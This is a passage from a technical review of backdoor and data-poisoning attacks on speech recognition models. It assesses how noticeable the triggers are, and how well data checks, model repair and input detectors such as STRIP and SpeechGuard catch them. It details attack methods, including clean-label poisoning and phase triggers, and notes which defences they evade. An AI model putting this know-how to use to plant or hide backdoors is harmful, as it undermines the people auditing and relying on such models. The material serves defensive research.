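The 2023 test by Cai and colleagues is the most useful for comparing triggers because the same people judged several attacks. The listeners called every clean clip natural, and every clip with an ultrasonic tone, which they could not hear. None of the clips from PIBA, DABA or JingleBack, which uses guitar-style effects, sounded natural to them.

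The DABA and PIBA results also depend on the setting. Both attacks use sounds that are meant to pass unnoticed, such as music, everyday noise or birdsong. Someone who hears a bird while talking to a phone in a garden may think nothing of it, but the same bird is conspicuous in a one-second clip to a person judging whether the clip sounds natural. The test shows that people noticed these sounds when they listened closely, but it doesn't show that they would find them suspicious in daily life. For JingleBack, Cai and colleagues used the style with the highest attack success rate, and they say that other styles might be harder to notice.

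*SPBA* reports a listening test with the same design as the one in *EmoAttack*, with average scores of 4.12 for clean speech, 3.67 for BadNets, 3.72 for PBSM, 3.94 for VSVC and 3.98 for the new attack. All five scores are identical to those in *EmoAttack*, even though the two papers' new attacks are different. Two software-computed figures in the same table, 0.7354 and 0.7498, also appear in both papers, but as measurements of different things. Like the repeated baselines in *SPBA*, these numbers probably don't come from separate measurements. The scores should count as one test at most, and it is unclear which of the two new attacks the listeners heard.

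Yao and colleagues use the word "imperceptible" in the title of their paper on rhythm triggers, but the scores they report for what they call human perception come from a program that estimates speech quality, not from listeners.

### Quality ratings and detection tests

A mean opinion score is the average of people's ratings of a recording, usually on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). It measures how good the recording sounds, not whether people can tell that someone has altered it. If software turned a calm man's "stop" into an angry woman's "stop", both clips could score 4.5, but anyone who heard them together would know they were different. An unaltered clip recorded beside a busy road could also get a low score.

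In the test by Ye and colleagues, each person heard recordings before and after voice conversion and said that neither version sounded abnormal. The listeners could probably also hear that the speaker had changed, but Ye and colleagues did not ask about that.

The scores in *EmoAttack* are harder to interpret because they combine a question about content with one about whether the speech sounds normal, so a low score could mean unclear words or a strange voice. The altered clips scored only 0.14 points below clean speech, but the paper does not report how much the ratings varied, so readers cannot tell whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

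A detection test mixes altered and clean clips and asks people to tell them apart. It needs two numbers:

- The hit rate is the share of altered clips that the listener calls altered.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of clean clips that the listener calls altered.

A listening test needs clean clips as well as altered ones to show whether people can hear a trigger. If two listeners each call 8 out of 10 altered clips "altered", they may seem equally good at hearing it. But if one also says "altered" for 8 out of 10 clean clips, she is only guessing and tends to give that answer, while a listener who says it for 1 out of 10 clean clips can hear a difference. The description of the 2022 pitch test doesn't mention any clean clips.

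The 2022 voice test by Cai and colleagues is the only true detection test in the table. They report only that all 20 students failed to distinguish the clips, and give no hit or false-alarm rates. Someone guessing on 20 clips will get 10 right on average and at least 15 right about 2% of the time. If 20 people all guess, the chance that at least one gets 15 or more right is about 34%. Without individual scores, readers cannot tell whether everyone was close to 10 or a few people did better.

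The result is also surprising. If the experimenters used a single trigger voice, as in their main attack, all ten altered clips had that voice, while the clean clips came from a dataset with almost 1,900 speakers. A listener who knew to compare voices might have solved the task quickly. The students had passed a Chinese university English test, so English was probably not their first language, and native speakers might notice more.

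A stricter method is the ABX test. The listener hears clips A and B, then clip X, which is a copy of one of them, and says which one it matches. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) used this method for adversarial noise. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers with high-quality equipment compared 12 pairs of five-second clips, plus two easy pairs to check that they were paying attention. Their average accuracy was slightly above 50%, but the 95% confidence interval extended down to 47.8%, so the difference could be due to chance. The paper acknowledges that a less cautious statistical test might have detected a difference, and calls the result preliminary.

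### What 20 listeners can show

When nobody in a test notices a trigger, the true detection rate may still be well above zero. Let *p* be the share of people who would notice it. If the listeners are independent and typical of that population, the chance that all 20 miss it is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

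None of the 20 volunteers in the 2022 pitch test heard the inserted signal, but the true detection rate could still be as high as about 14%. At that rate, if ten people checked the recordings, the chance that at least one of them would notice the signal is about 78%.

| Listeners, none of whom noticed | 95% upper bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

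A volunteer who cannot hear the signal in one clip will probably miss it in the other 19 as well, so the 400 clips played to the 20 volunteers should not be treated as 400 independent trials. Doing so would lower the bound to about 0.7%. Playing more clips to each person would improve the estimate of what that person can hear, but estimating how many people can hear the signal requires more volunteers.

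### What automatic measures can replace

Researchers often use software instead of listeners because it can score thousands of clips cheaply and always gives the same clip the same score. But each software measure tests something narrower than whether a person would notice the trigger.

The signal-to-noise ratio helps other researchers reproduce the level of an added sound, but it does not account for masking or the limits of hearing. A 21 kHz tone and a 3 kHz tone can have the same ratio, although people can hear only the 3 kHz tone. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), the triggers are clicks with a ratio between −3 and +3 decibels, so their energy ranges from twice to half that of the speech. Clicks that strong are probably easy to hear.

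The ratio also averages over time. If a 20-millisecond click has a hundredth of the energy of the speech in a one-second clip, the ratio for the whole clip is 20 decibels. But the click lasts only a fiftieth of the clip, so while it plays, its power is half the average power of the speech, a ratio of only 3 decibels.

The signal-to-noise ratio can be meaningless for speech-property triggers. For example, reversing the sign of every number in a waveform produces a recording that sounds the same. But the ratio counts the difference between the two recordings as noise. That difference is twice the original waveform and has four times its power, so the ratio is −6 decibels.

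Other software is designed to predict the rating that people would give. NISQA, UTMOS and SSL-MOS do this without comparing the recording to the original. They can rank large numbers of clips when their predictions match human ratings, but for PBSM their predictions don't match human ratings or one another. The table combines results from Cai et al., Yao et al. and Xiong et al.

| How the clips were judged | Clean speech | PBSM |
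|---|---|---|
| Ten people, asked whether clips sound natural | 100% | 98% |
| Ten people, rating from 0 to 5 | 4.12 | 3.72 |
| SSL-MOS | 4.31 | 3.14 |
| NISQA | 4.07 | 1.85 |
| UTMOS | 4.08 | 1.29 |

Different recordings may explain part of the gap. The people in the first row heard short commands, while Xiong and colleagues used longer recordings for speaker identification and made their own version of the attack. But the three programs scored the same PBSM clips, and SSL-MOS gave 44.9% of them a score above 3, while UTMOS gave none. A single program's score is therefore weak evidence that a trigger is easy or hard to notice.

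A high predicted quality score can be a sign of tampering. Ye and colleagues found that converted speech scored higher on NISQA than the original recordings, probably because voice conversion removed some of the noise. They count this as an advantage for the attacker, but an unusually clean clip could stand out among recordings from cheap microphones.

PESQ, the program used to evaluate the rhythm trigger, compares an altered recording with a reference. Its scores go up to 4.5, and a clip compared with itself should score close to that. Yao and colleagues report 2.43 for clean speech and 2.37 and 2.25 for the rhythm-changed clips. Given the low score for clean speech, they must have compared it with something other than itself, so the scores do not show how close each altered clip was to its own original. PESQ is also a poor measure of changes in rhythm because it was designed for telephone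 networks, which do not stretch words to twice their length.

Transcription errors can show whether a trigger makes words harder to recognize. The word error rate is the number of words that a transcription program replaces, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. When Xiong and colleagues applied their phase trigger to 1,000 recordings, the error rate of the transcription model Whisper rose only from 6.48% to 6.73%. This is good evidence that the speech remained intelligible, but even a loud beep between two words might not cause any errors. Similarly, if phoneme substitution changes "stop" to "stob" and the program still transcribes it as "stop", the word counts as correct, even if a careful listener could hear the wrong consonant.

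### Hearing one command and reviewing many clips

People can notice a trigger when it is used near them or when they review training data. Someone near a device hears a triggered command once, often while doing something else, and has no clean version to compare it with. A reviewer can use headphones, replay clips and compare hundreds of them.

The listening tests match neither situation well. Participants knew they were judging recordings, so they probably listened more carefully than someone using a phone. But they heard at most a few dozen clips and usually judged them one at a time or in pairs, so they had less chance than a reviewer to find a pattern. The *PhantomSound* test comes closest to ordinary use because its volunteers imagined they were talking to an assistant.

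Even a tiny chance of noticing each altered clip adds up for a reviewer. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 one-second clips has 100 altered ones, and a reviewer has a 1% chance of noticing each, independently of the others. If she listens to the whole dataset, which takes less than three hours without pauses, the chance that she notices at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A reviewer who listens to 200 randomly chosen clips will encounter about two altered ones and has only about a 2% chance of noticing any. The calculation for the whole dataset overestimates the chance of detection if this reviewer cannot hear the trigger at all, because listening to more clips then does not help.

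For voice triggers, the repetition of one voice across clips is a stronger clue than the sound of any single clip. The second version of Speech Commands has about 40 clips per speaker and 35 words, so an average speaker contributes little more than one clip of each word. If 100 clips labeled "stop" all had the same voice, a reviewer could notice the repetition even if every clip sounded natural.

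Clean-label poisoning increases this repetition. In 2023 experiments, Cai and colleagues altered 9% of the samples, and the voice trigger had an average attack success rate of 73%. If the altered samples were 9% of a training set with ten equally common words, about nine out of ten clips of the target word had the same voice.

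## Can checks of the training data or the model find a backdoor?

Checks of the training data or the trained model can find some backdoors. An ordinary accuracy test can't, because its recordings don't contain the trigger. A tester could add sounds or effects to the recordings and look for one that changes the answers, but there are far too many to try, and one that is close to the trigger may have no effect. In one attack by Xiong and colleagues, the trigger is a filter that acts around a particular frequency. When they moved that frequency by 500 hertz in either direction, the attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 1.5% or less.

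An auditor therefore has to look for traces that the attacker left while planting the backdoor. Someone with the training data can check whether the labels match the recordings and whether any recordings form unusual groups. Someone with only the finished model can examine the network or train it further.

### Labels

False labels are the easiest trace to find. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 100 of a company's 10,000 clips and relabels them "stop". The company can train a second model on data it trusts, run it on every clip, and compare its predictions with the labels. If that model is right 95% of the time, its predictions will differ from nearly all of the 100 false labels and about 5% of the 9,900 correct ones. That leaves roughly 600 one-second clips, which a person can play in ten minutes. Even if the reviewer can't hear the trigger, they can tell that a label is false by hearing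 that the word isn't "stop".

This check is harder for other tasks. A reviewer has to know the voices to notice that a recording has the wrong speaker's name on it, and people often disagree about which emotion they hear.

Checking for wrong labels doesn't catch clean-label poisoning, because the attacker alters only recordings that already have the target label. In earlier tests, adding only a sound, such as a whistle, often worked poorly. A stronger version of the attack also alters the speech so that the words mislead the network.

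In *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024) tested the stronger version on spoken language understanding, which here means identifying the action, object and location in a command. They used a public collection of about 30,000 short commands. The attacker's goal was to make the model interpret "activate" commands as "deactivate" commands whenever the recording contained a short car horn.

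The attacker adds faint noise to recordings of "deactivate" commands until a substitute network, trained on clean data, classifies each one as "activate". They then add the horn and leave the label as "deactivate". The label still matches the spoken words, so a reviewer who compares the two finds nothing wrong. When the victim trains a model on these recordings, the altered speech has features of "activate", so the horn becomes the most useful clue to the "deactivate" label.

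The table shows the attack success rates. For the last column, the attacker chose the "deactivate" commands that the substitute network already recognised least well.

| Share of usable commands altered | False labels | Correct labels, random commands | Correct labels, hard commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 1.8% | 80.8% |
| 2% | 99.5% | 0.8% | 84.3% |
| 5% | 94.7% | 21.0% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
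| 20% | 97.6% | 94.3% | 99.7% |

The abstract gives these shares as percentages of the training data, but in the experiments they are percentages of only the commands that the attacker could use. The poisoning rate for the whole training set is therefore lower.

The team also reached 99.3% with hard commands by altering only 1.5% of the usable ones, but that run was lucky. Ten repeats with different random starting values averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 percentage points. When the team altered 10%, ten repeats averaged 93.5%, and the worst reached 87.9%. An attacker who supplies the data usually gets one attempt, so the averages are a better guide to the threat than the best results.

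The set-up also favoured the attacker, who knew the design of the victim's network and how the victim would train it. The two kinds of command can differ by one short word, as in "turn on the lights" and "turn off the lights", which probably makes it easier to disguise one as the other. The clean model mistook about 1% of the "deactivate" commands for "activate" ones.

Altered recordings with correct labels also leave other traces. Li Xinyuan and colleagues used a detector of adversarial noise, trained on a different collection of speech, to remove suspicious recordings before training. Given one altered and one clean recording, the detector rated the altered one as more suspicious only 66% to 78% of the time. Yet removing the recordings it flagged cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 1.1% when 10% of the usable commands were altered, and from 99.7% to 23.7% when 20% were. Clean-label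 attacks need a minimum number of altered recordings to work, so removing some of them may be enough to stop an attack.

Cleaning the recordings worked less well than removing them. With a program that filters out adversarial noise, ten runs at 10% still averaged 46.9%, probably because the program left the horn in place. The attacker did not know about either defence or try to evade it.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *DRL-CLBA*, made another trace harder to find by using a trigger that differs in every recording. A network hides a short sound inside each recording and adapts it to the speech. The attacker then keeps the correct labels on clips of the target word but alters their audio in many small steps, until a substitute network represents the clips almost as it represents triggered clips of another word. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, chooses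 the steps.

At a poisoning rate of 0.8%, the attack success rate averaged about 88% on Speech Commands, 90% on a collection of spoken digits and 88% on 20 words from audiobooks. These averages were calculated from the individual results for four networks, because two of the averages in the paper's text don't match its table. An ultrasonic tone adapted to clean-label poisoning averaged only 34% on Speech Commands. The new attack's success rate fell to between 77% and 84% when the victim's network had a different design from the substitute.

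### Groups of similar recordings

Before a network chooses a label, it turns each recording into a list of numbers, called features, that describe the recording. Cai and colleagues found that triggered clips form a separate group in the features of a backdoored network. An auditor can look for such a group among the training clips that share a label.

Two methods from 2018, both first tested on other kinds of data, do this in different ways. Activation clustering sorts the clips with a given label into groups and looks for a suspicious one. Spectral signatures gives each clip a score. If *h* is the clip's list of features, *μ* the average for its label and *v* the direction in which clips with that label vary most, the score is

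(v · (h − μ))²

The auditor removes the clips with the highest scores. Both methods take their features from a network trained on the false labels and work best when altered clips are a small minority of their class.

In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2023), Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues learned the features without labels. They gave two copies of a network differently distorted versions of the same clip and trained one copy to match the other's output. They then sorted the clips into 1,000 groups by their features, took the most common label in each group, and discarded every clip with a different label. A second round of sorting, with features adjusted to separate the words better, made the filter more accurate.

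The filter checks labels automatically. If an attacker adds a quiet clap to a clip of "happy" and labels it "left", the clip still resembles other clips of "happy", so it falls in a group where few clips are labeled "left", and the filter removes it.

The team tested the defence on the 12-class version of Speech Commands, which has 85,511 training clips. The attacker added a clap at a tenth of its normal volume to 10% of the clips in the class for miscellaneous words and relabelled them "left". These clips, about 5,400 in total, outnumbered the 3,577 real clips of "left". The table shows what each defence removed and how well the attack worked after retraining.

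| Defence | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% |
| Random removal | 29.78% | 30.04% | 99.51% |
| Activation clustering | 4.23% | 24.39% | 99.26% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27% | 43.29% | 99.51% |
| Label-free features, one round | 99.57% | 7.42% | 1.72% |
| Label-free features, two rounds | 99.72% | 5.50% | 0.25% |
| Perfect filter | 100% | 0% | 0.25% |

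The remaining 0.25% is one test clip out of 408. The network also got that clip wrong when a perfect filter was used, so the mistake may be an ordinary error. The filter's main drawback is that it also removes about 4,400 clean clips. On a training set with no poisoned clips, the filter lowered accuracy from 94.56% to 93.76%.

A filter has to remove almost all of the poisoned clips to stop this kind of attack. Spectral signatures removed 70% of them, but about 1,600 remained and the attack worked as well as before. Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen poisoned clips were enough for a high attack success rate. Their own filter removed 97.56% of the poisoned clips when the trigger was a dog's bark, but the attack still succeeded 22% of the time.

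When the clap was at half its normal volume instead of a tenth, the defence removed only 0.02% of the poisoned clips, and the attack success rate was 99.51%. The louder clap probably made the altered clips resemble one another more than they resembled other recordings of the same words. They would then form their own groups, in which "left" is the most common label, and the filter would keep them. A listener would be more likely to notice the louder clap, so human review could catch some of the clips the filter misses.

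A speech-property trigger might exploit the same weakness. If an attacker converts hundreds of clips to one voice, the features may group them by voice instead of by word. Replacing a phoneme would be less likely to get past the filter, because the features of a "stob" clip labelled "go" should still be close to those of "stop" clips. The team tested neither design. The filter is also unlikely to catch clean-label poisoning, since an altered clip of the target word has the same label as its neighbours.

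An auditor who guesses the target label can discard far fewer clean clips. In the main test, about two thirds of the discarded clips had the label "left". Discarding only those cut the loss of clean clips from 5.50% to 0.26%, though the attack success rate rose to 5.15%. This shortcut is risky when few clips are poisoned. In a test where the attacker altered about 300 clips of "no", the shortcut removed clips from the wrong class, and the attack still succeeded 97.53% of the time.

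### Reconstructing the trigger

A company that buys a finished model may have no training data to inspect. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced for image models in 2019, tries to work out the trigger from the model alone. *SpeechGuard* (2026) groups it with defences used before a model goes into service, rather than with detectors that examine each recording as it arrives.

For every label, the method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any clean input. With an image or a spectrogram *x*, a mask *m* sets where the pattern *δ* covers the input:

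x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × δ

The search is for the smallest mask that makes the model answer with the chosen label. Making the model label every word "left" should normally take a large change, but if a backdoor leads to "left", a small change resembling the trigger should be enough.

The auditor then looks for a label whose mask is unusually small. For a mask of size *s*, the anomaly index is

|s − median| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

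Suppose the typical mask has size 100 and the median distance from that size is 10. A label whose mask has size 60 gets an index of 40 / 14.8, or 2.7, which is above the usual threshold of 2. A label whose mask has size 75 gets 1.7, so the method would not flag it.

The method assumes that one small pattern, placed in the same way on any input, can reproduce the trigger. This holds reasonably well for a tone or a fixed spoken fragment, but poorly for a change of pitch, voice or rhythm, which alters each recording in a way that depends on the speech in it.

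It also assumes that the attacker chose a target label, but the backdoor that Yun and colleagues put into general speech models has none. Several defences designed for general image and text models also search for a target class, which is one reason Yun and colleagues ruled them out.

### Pruning and further training

An auditor can also try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Pruning deletes neurons, the small units that make up a network. The auditor runs clean recordings through the network, measures how strongly each neuron responds on average, and deletes the least active ones. This assumes that backdoor neurons stay inactive until the trigger is present. Fine-pruning adds training on clean recordings to repair the damage from the deletions.

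Cai and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for their pitch and voice triggers, which are complex and affect the whole clip. In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025) switched off one neuron at a time in a backdoored network and measured how the errors changed on clean and triggered clips. Some neurons helped the network both recognise words and respond to the trigger, so deleting them weakens both abilities.

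Fine-tuning on clean recordings keeps all the neurons and relies on further training to overwrite the backdoor. But clean recordings contain no trigger, so the backdoor causes hardly any errors for the training to correct. Zhou and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning on 5% of the clean training data, the ultrasonic attack still succeeded 100% of the time and JingleBack, the attack with guitar-style effects, succeeded 72% of the time.

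Their alternative is based on the size of the gradients. Neurons that contributed to the backdoor had larger gradients than other neurons on most clean clips. The team therefore added a penalty for large gradients to the usual error *L*:

L + λ × ‖∇L‖

Here ∇L is the gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then penalizes the neurons with the largest gradients most heavily. The table shows average results on ten words from Speech Commands, with 10% of the data poisoned. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy.

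| Network | No defence | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.72%, 94.54% | 25.04%, 31.62% | 9.73%, 90.40% |
| LSTM | 94.85%, 94.78% | 79.57%, 70.85% | 10.85%, 87.11% |
| Small CNN | 99.62%, 90.58% | 65.03%, 63.24% | 32.17%, 80.55% |
| Keyword Transformer | 96.02%, 91.32% | 20.18%, 71.51% | 16.60%, 84.26% |
| EAT | 99.54%, 95.48% | 0.00%, 10.03% | 2.86%, 95.14% |

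The rows average different sets of attacks, so they can't be compared to find the safest network. The last two rows cover only the pitch attack PBSM and the voice attack VSVC. Fine-pruning reduced the success of these two attacks to zero on EAT, but accuracy on clean audio fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten words.

Fine-tuning with the penalty did much better. It was least effective on the small CNN, which matters because keyword spotting often requires small networks. It also did not lower *FlowMur*'s attack success rate when the ResNet had to recognise 30 words. The rate was 41.31% before the repair and 42.40% after it.

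More clean data helped. In tests of three attacks on the ResNet, using 10% of the training data instead of 5% raised clean accuracy to about 93%, and the attacks succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. The auditor has to know that these recordings are clean, which is difficult if they come from the same supplier as the rest.

The effect of ordinary fine-tuning varies widely with the attack and the task. Ye and colleagues found that it halved the success of their voice attack on spoken commands but had little effect on speaker recognition, even after 20 passes through the clean data. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two spoken-digit classifiers for 40 passes, their clean-label attack still succeeded about 60% of the time on one and more than 65% on the other. Pruning weakened that attack only when it also made the classifiers worse at recognising digits. Huang and colleagues also claim in their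 abstract that the attack resists spectral signatures, but they report no result for this in the paper.

Krčo and colleagues used a natural voice as the trigger and found a similar contrast between two larger models. Fine-tuning the transcription model Whisper-medium on any of three clean datasets cut the attack success rate to 2.3% or less. On the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, fine-tuning on one dataset reduced the rate only from about 46% to 32%, averaged over two target speakers. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled recordings of the target speakers removed that backdoor, but an auditor would not know whose voices to include.

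Training a backdoored speech model for long enough can weaken the backdoor more than pruning does. When Yun and colleagues pruned 60% of their backdoored model, its word error rate on triggered recordings fell from 98.4% to 37.3%, but the rate on clean recordings rose from 11.4% to 23.4%. Training the whole model on at least 80 hours of transcribed speech brought the error rate on triggered recordings below 20%. This took almost 13 times as long as their standard fine-tuning, and few tasks other than transcription have that much labelled data.

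### GDBack, a trigger made from phase

GDBack, the attack by Xiong and colleagues, is a useful test of checks on the model because its trigger hardly changes how a recording looks or sounds. It targets speaker identification, so its results may not carry over to models that recognize spoken commands.

The trigger is an all-pass filter. Such a filter leaves the strength of every frequency the same but shifts its phase. If φₓ is the phase of the original recording at a given frequency and φ_A is the shift, the new phase is

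φ_y = φₓ + φ_A

The phase shift at each frequency is the same for every recording, but the resulting phase also depends on the speech. Because the shift varies with frequency, the filter delays some frequencies more than others. The attack is named after this delay, which is called group delay.

In the tests of GDBack, the attacker altered 5% of the training recordings and relabelled them as one target speaker. Across two datasets and three networks, the attack success rate averaged 97.00% and was never below 94.66%. The PBSM attack succeeded more often in all six tests, but GDBack is harder to notice.

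To confirm that phase was the cue, the team tested the filter's effects separately. A backdoored network chose the target speaker 99.8% of the time when only the phase was altered, but 0.3% of the time with only the filter's small side effects on strength. Reversing the filter lowered the rate to 0.1%, but an auditor could do this only if they knew which filter the attacker had used.

Two of the three networks learned the trigger from spectral features, even though a mel-spectrogram discards the phase in each frame. This is probably because delaying a frequency moves some of its energy into later frames, which leaves traces of the delay in the pattern across overlapping frames. These traces are too faint for a person to notice in the spectrogram.

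Neural Cleanse did not find the backdoor. The target speaker had an anomaly index of 1.71, below the threshold of 2, and several other speakers had similar or higher scores. Lowering the threshold would also have flagged speakers who were not the target. With 251 speakers, some high scores are likely by chance. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about six speakers would have masks small enough to exceed the threshold without any backdoor.

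Attempts to repair the model also failed. Fine-tuning ECAPA-TDNN, one of the networks that use spectral features, on 5% of the clean training data for 50 passes barely changed the attack success rate. Pruning lowered the rate substantially only when the network also became much worse at identifying speakers.

The team then tried changing the recordings before they reached the network. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate for audiobook recordings.

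| Change to the recording | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9%, 99.7% | 99.6%, 98.7% | 99.3%, 94.9% |
| Lower sampling rate (8 kHz) | 10.3%, 91.8% | 10.0%, 78.4% | 55.6%, 96.7% |
| Remove sound above 3.4 kHz | 13.6%, 98.9% | 13.4%, 96.8% | 94.1%, 98.2% |
| Random small phase changes | 98.9%, 99.7% | 99.6%, 98.7% | 99.2%, 94.9% |
| Random all-pass filter | 98.9%, 99.7% | 99.6%, 98.8% | 98.3%, 93.4% |

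Random changes to the phase had almost no effect. Removing high frequencies made ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector misidentify almost everyone, so the trigger's high success rates in those tests are hard to interpret. The two networks may often choose the target speaker even without the trigger, and the team reports no test of this. The result for RawNet3 is clearer because it still identified 94% of clean recordings after losing everything above 3.4 kHz, and the trigger still worked 98% of the time.

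The trigger also worked when played aloud. The team played 200 triggered recordings for each network through a phone's loudspeaker and recorded them with a computer one metre away in an ordinary room. The attack success rate was 96.5% on ECAPA-TDNN, 99% on x-vector and 78% on RawNet3.

Xiong and colleagues did not test any check of the training data, where this attack is easiest to find. If all 251 speakers had equal numbers of recordings, each would start with about 0.4% of the dataset. Relabelling 5% of the dataset as one person would give that person about 14 times as many recordings as anyone else, and more than 90% of those recordings would be in other people's voices. An auditor could find the target by counting the labels, without examining phase.

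## Can a triggered recording be caught as it arrives?

A defender can catch many triggered recordings as they arrive, especially when the trigger is an added sound. Triggers that change the speech itself are harder to catch, and no detector discussed here has been tested on a phoneme trigger. These defences need neither the training data nor the model's files, so they suit a customer who only sends sound to someone else's model. Some alter every recording to try to destroy the trigger. Others give the model altered copies of a recording and look for unusual responses.

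### Filtering and resampling

Removing everything above 8 kHz stops a 21 kHz tone without affecting ordinary recognition in most speech models, because they never use those frequencies. An attacker can choose a lower tone, but a filter strict enough to remove it starts to remove speech too. Telephone lines traditionally carry little above 3.4 kHz, which is why callers confuse "s" with "f". Filtering at that limit did not stop the phase trigger of Xiong and colleagues, even though it ruined ordinary recognition on two of their three networks.

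Filters work better against fragile triggers. Wang and colleagues cite *TrojanModel*, which attacks transcription with a specially optimised noise that low-pass filtering and resampling can neutralise. The result was less clear for the natural-voice backdoor of Krčo and colleagues. Limiting recordings to the telephone band cut the backdoor's average success rate on Whisper-medium from 90.2% to 53.2%. The standard deviation across three training runs was 49 points, so the filter probably disabled the backdoor in one run and hardly affected it in another.

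Krčo and colleagues also tried two programs that disguise a speaker's voice. The first shifts the voice's resonances but keeps its rhythm and intonation. The second transcribes the speech and generates it again in a different voice. On the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the first cut the attack's success rate from about 46% to 11%, averaged over two target speakers, and the second cut it to less than 1%. But when the attacker included disguised recordings in the poisoned training data, the rates rose to 94% and 87%.

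Deleting part of the recording is another option. Yun and colleagues removed a fixed share of the input frames and judged this unsuitable against their backdoor. Voice-activity detection keeps only the parts that contain speech, so it can weaken the attack on Whisper in *Hidden in Plain Sound*, where the trigger is an environmental sound.

### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned a strength of backdoors into a way to detect them. A good trigger works on any input, so it should still work when the defender mixes the input with something else. The method, which they first tested on images, has four steps:

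1. Make *N* copies of the incoming recording.
2. Mix each copy with a different clean recording.
3. Run the model on every mixture and measure how uncertain its answers are.
4. Flag the recording if the average uncertainty is below a threshold.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If yₙ,ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class *i* for mixture *n*, the average entropy is

H = −(1/N) × Σₙ Σᵢ yₙ,ᵢ log₂ yₙ,ᵢ

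Suppose the input is "go" and the defender mixes it with "seven". If the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, its output has an entropy of 1 bit. If the input also contains a trigger for "stop", the model may give "stop" a probability of 0.99 and one other word 0.01, which is an entropy of 0.08 bits.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean recordings. With 2,000 of them, setting it at the 20th lowest entropy gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The miss rate is the share of triggered recordings that the defender fails to flag. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

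*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) applied STRIP to the ten spoken digits in Speech Commands. The trigger was a random noise, and STRIP made 100 mixtures per recording. The table shows the miss rates for two convolutional networks, excluding triggered clips that failed to activate the backdoor.

| False-alarm rate | Missed, network using the waveform | Missed, network using a spectrogram |
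|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.40% | 4.65% |
| 3% | 3.55% | 5.45% |
| 1% | 5.35% | 7.75% |
| 0.5% | 8.05% | 9.25% |

The abstract reports an average miss rate of 3.55% for audio at a 3% false-alarm rate, but that figure is for the waveform network alone. The average across both networks is 4.5%.

STRIP's inventors acknowledge that it is weak against triggers that work on only some classes. In an image test, they built a backdoor that worked on seven of ten classes, and concluded that a defender with no triggered examples would probably miss it. STRIP might also miss the speech backdoor in which Cai and colleagues gave each word a different false label, because mixing another word into a triggered recording could change the model's answer, as it would for a clean recording.

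### SpeechGuard

*SpeechGuard* adapts STRIP to audio and tries to recover the spoken word. It appeared at a conference in 2024, before the detector STEP, although a free copy only went online in July 2026.

STRIP adds recordings together without adjusting their volume, so the added sound disturbs a quiet command much more than a loud one. *SpeechGuard* instead scales each added recording to a fixed signal-to-noise ratio. The experiments used a ratio of 10 decibels, which means the added sound has a tenth of the power of the incoming recording.

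Software then cleans a flagged recording. It turns the recording into a spectrogram and multiplies each cell by 1 or 0, keeping the cells where the speech has more energy than the trigger. The defender doesn't know which cells those are, so a neural network learns to predict them.

The experiments used ten Speech Commands words and a collection of spoken digits, with 1% of the training data altered. The table gives the results for Speech Commands, first for a small CNN and then for an LSTM with attention. Miss rates are measured at a 1% false-alarm rate. The last two columns show how often the model recognised triggered clips correctly after cleaning, and how many percentage points of accuracy it lost on clean clips put through the same process.

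| Trigger | Missed | Correct after cleaning | Accuracy lost on clean clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0%, 2.90% | 61.09%, 61.21% | 36.46, 31.75 |
| Environmental noise | 1.50%, 16.10% | 86.98%, 86.37% | 10.59, 7.76 |
| 6 kHz tone | 0.70%, 9.95% | 94.07%, 95.18% | 3.25, 0.63 |

Cleaning cut the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases. It recovered the word best when the trigger was the tone, which occupies a narrow band of frequencies. Random noise overlaps with speech at many frequencies, so removing it also removes much of the word. *SpeechGuard* calls the tone ultrasonic and inaudible, but it is at 6 kHz, which people can easily hear.

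Cleaning harms overall accuracy on clean speech less than the figures in the last column, because only flagged recordings go through it. If the detector flags 5% of clean clips and cleaning lowers accuracy on those clips by 36 percentage points, accuracy across all clean clips falls by about 1.8 points.

Training the cleaner is a bigger problem. It was trained on 100 triggered recordings that the detector had caught, each paired with a clean version, but a real defender has no clean version of an attacker's recording. If attacks are rare, most flagged recordings also won't contain a trigger. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and one attack per 1,000 ordinary commands, about ten of every 11 flagged recordings would be clean.

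### STEP

Wang and colleagues argue that STRIP uses only half of the available evidence. A trigger may be unusually robust to changes that destroy a recording's meaning, but unusually fragile under changes to the sound that preserve its meaning. Their detector, STEP, tests for both. It needs only the model's chosen label, whereas STRIP needs the probability of each label, which many commercial services don't provide.

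To destroy the meaning, STEP mixes the incoming recording *x* with a random clean one, *r*:

x′ = αx + (1 − α)r
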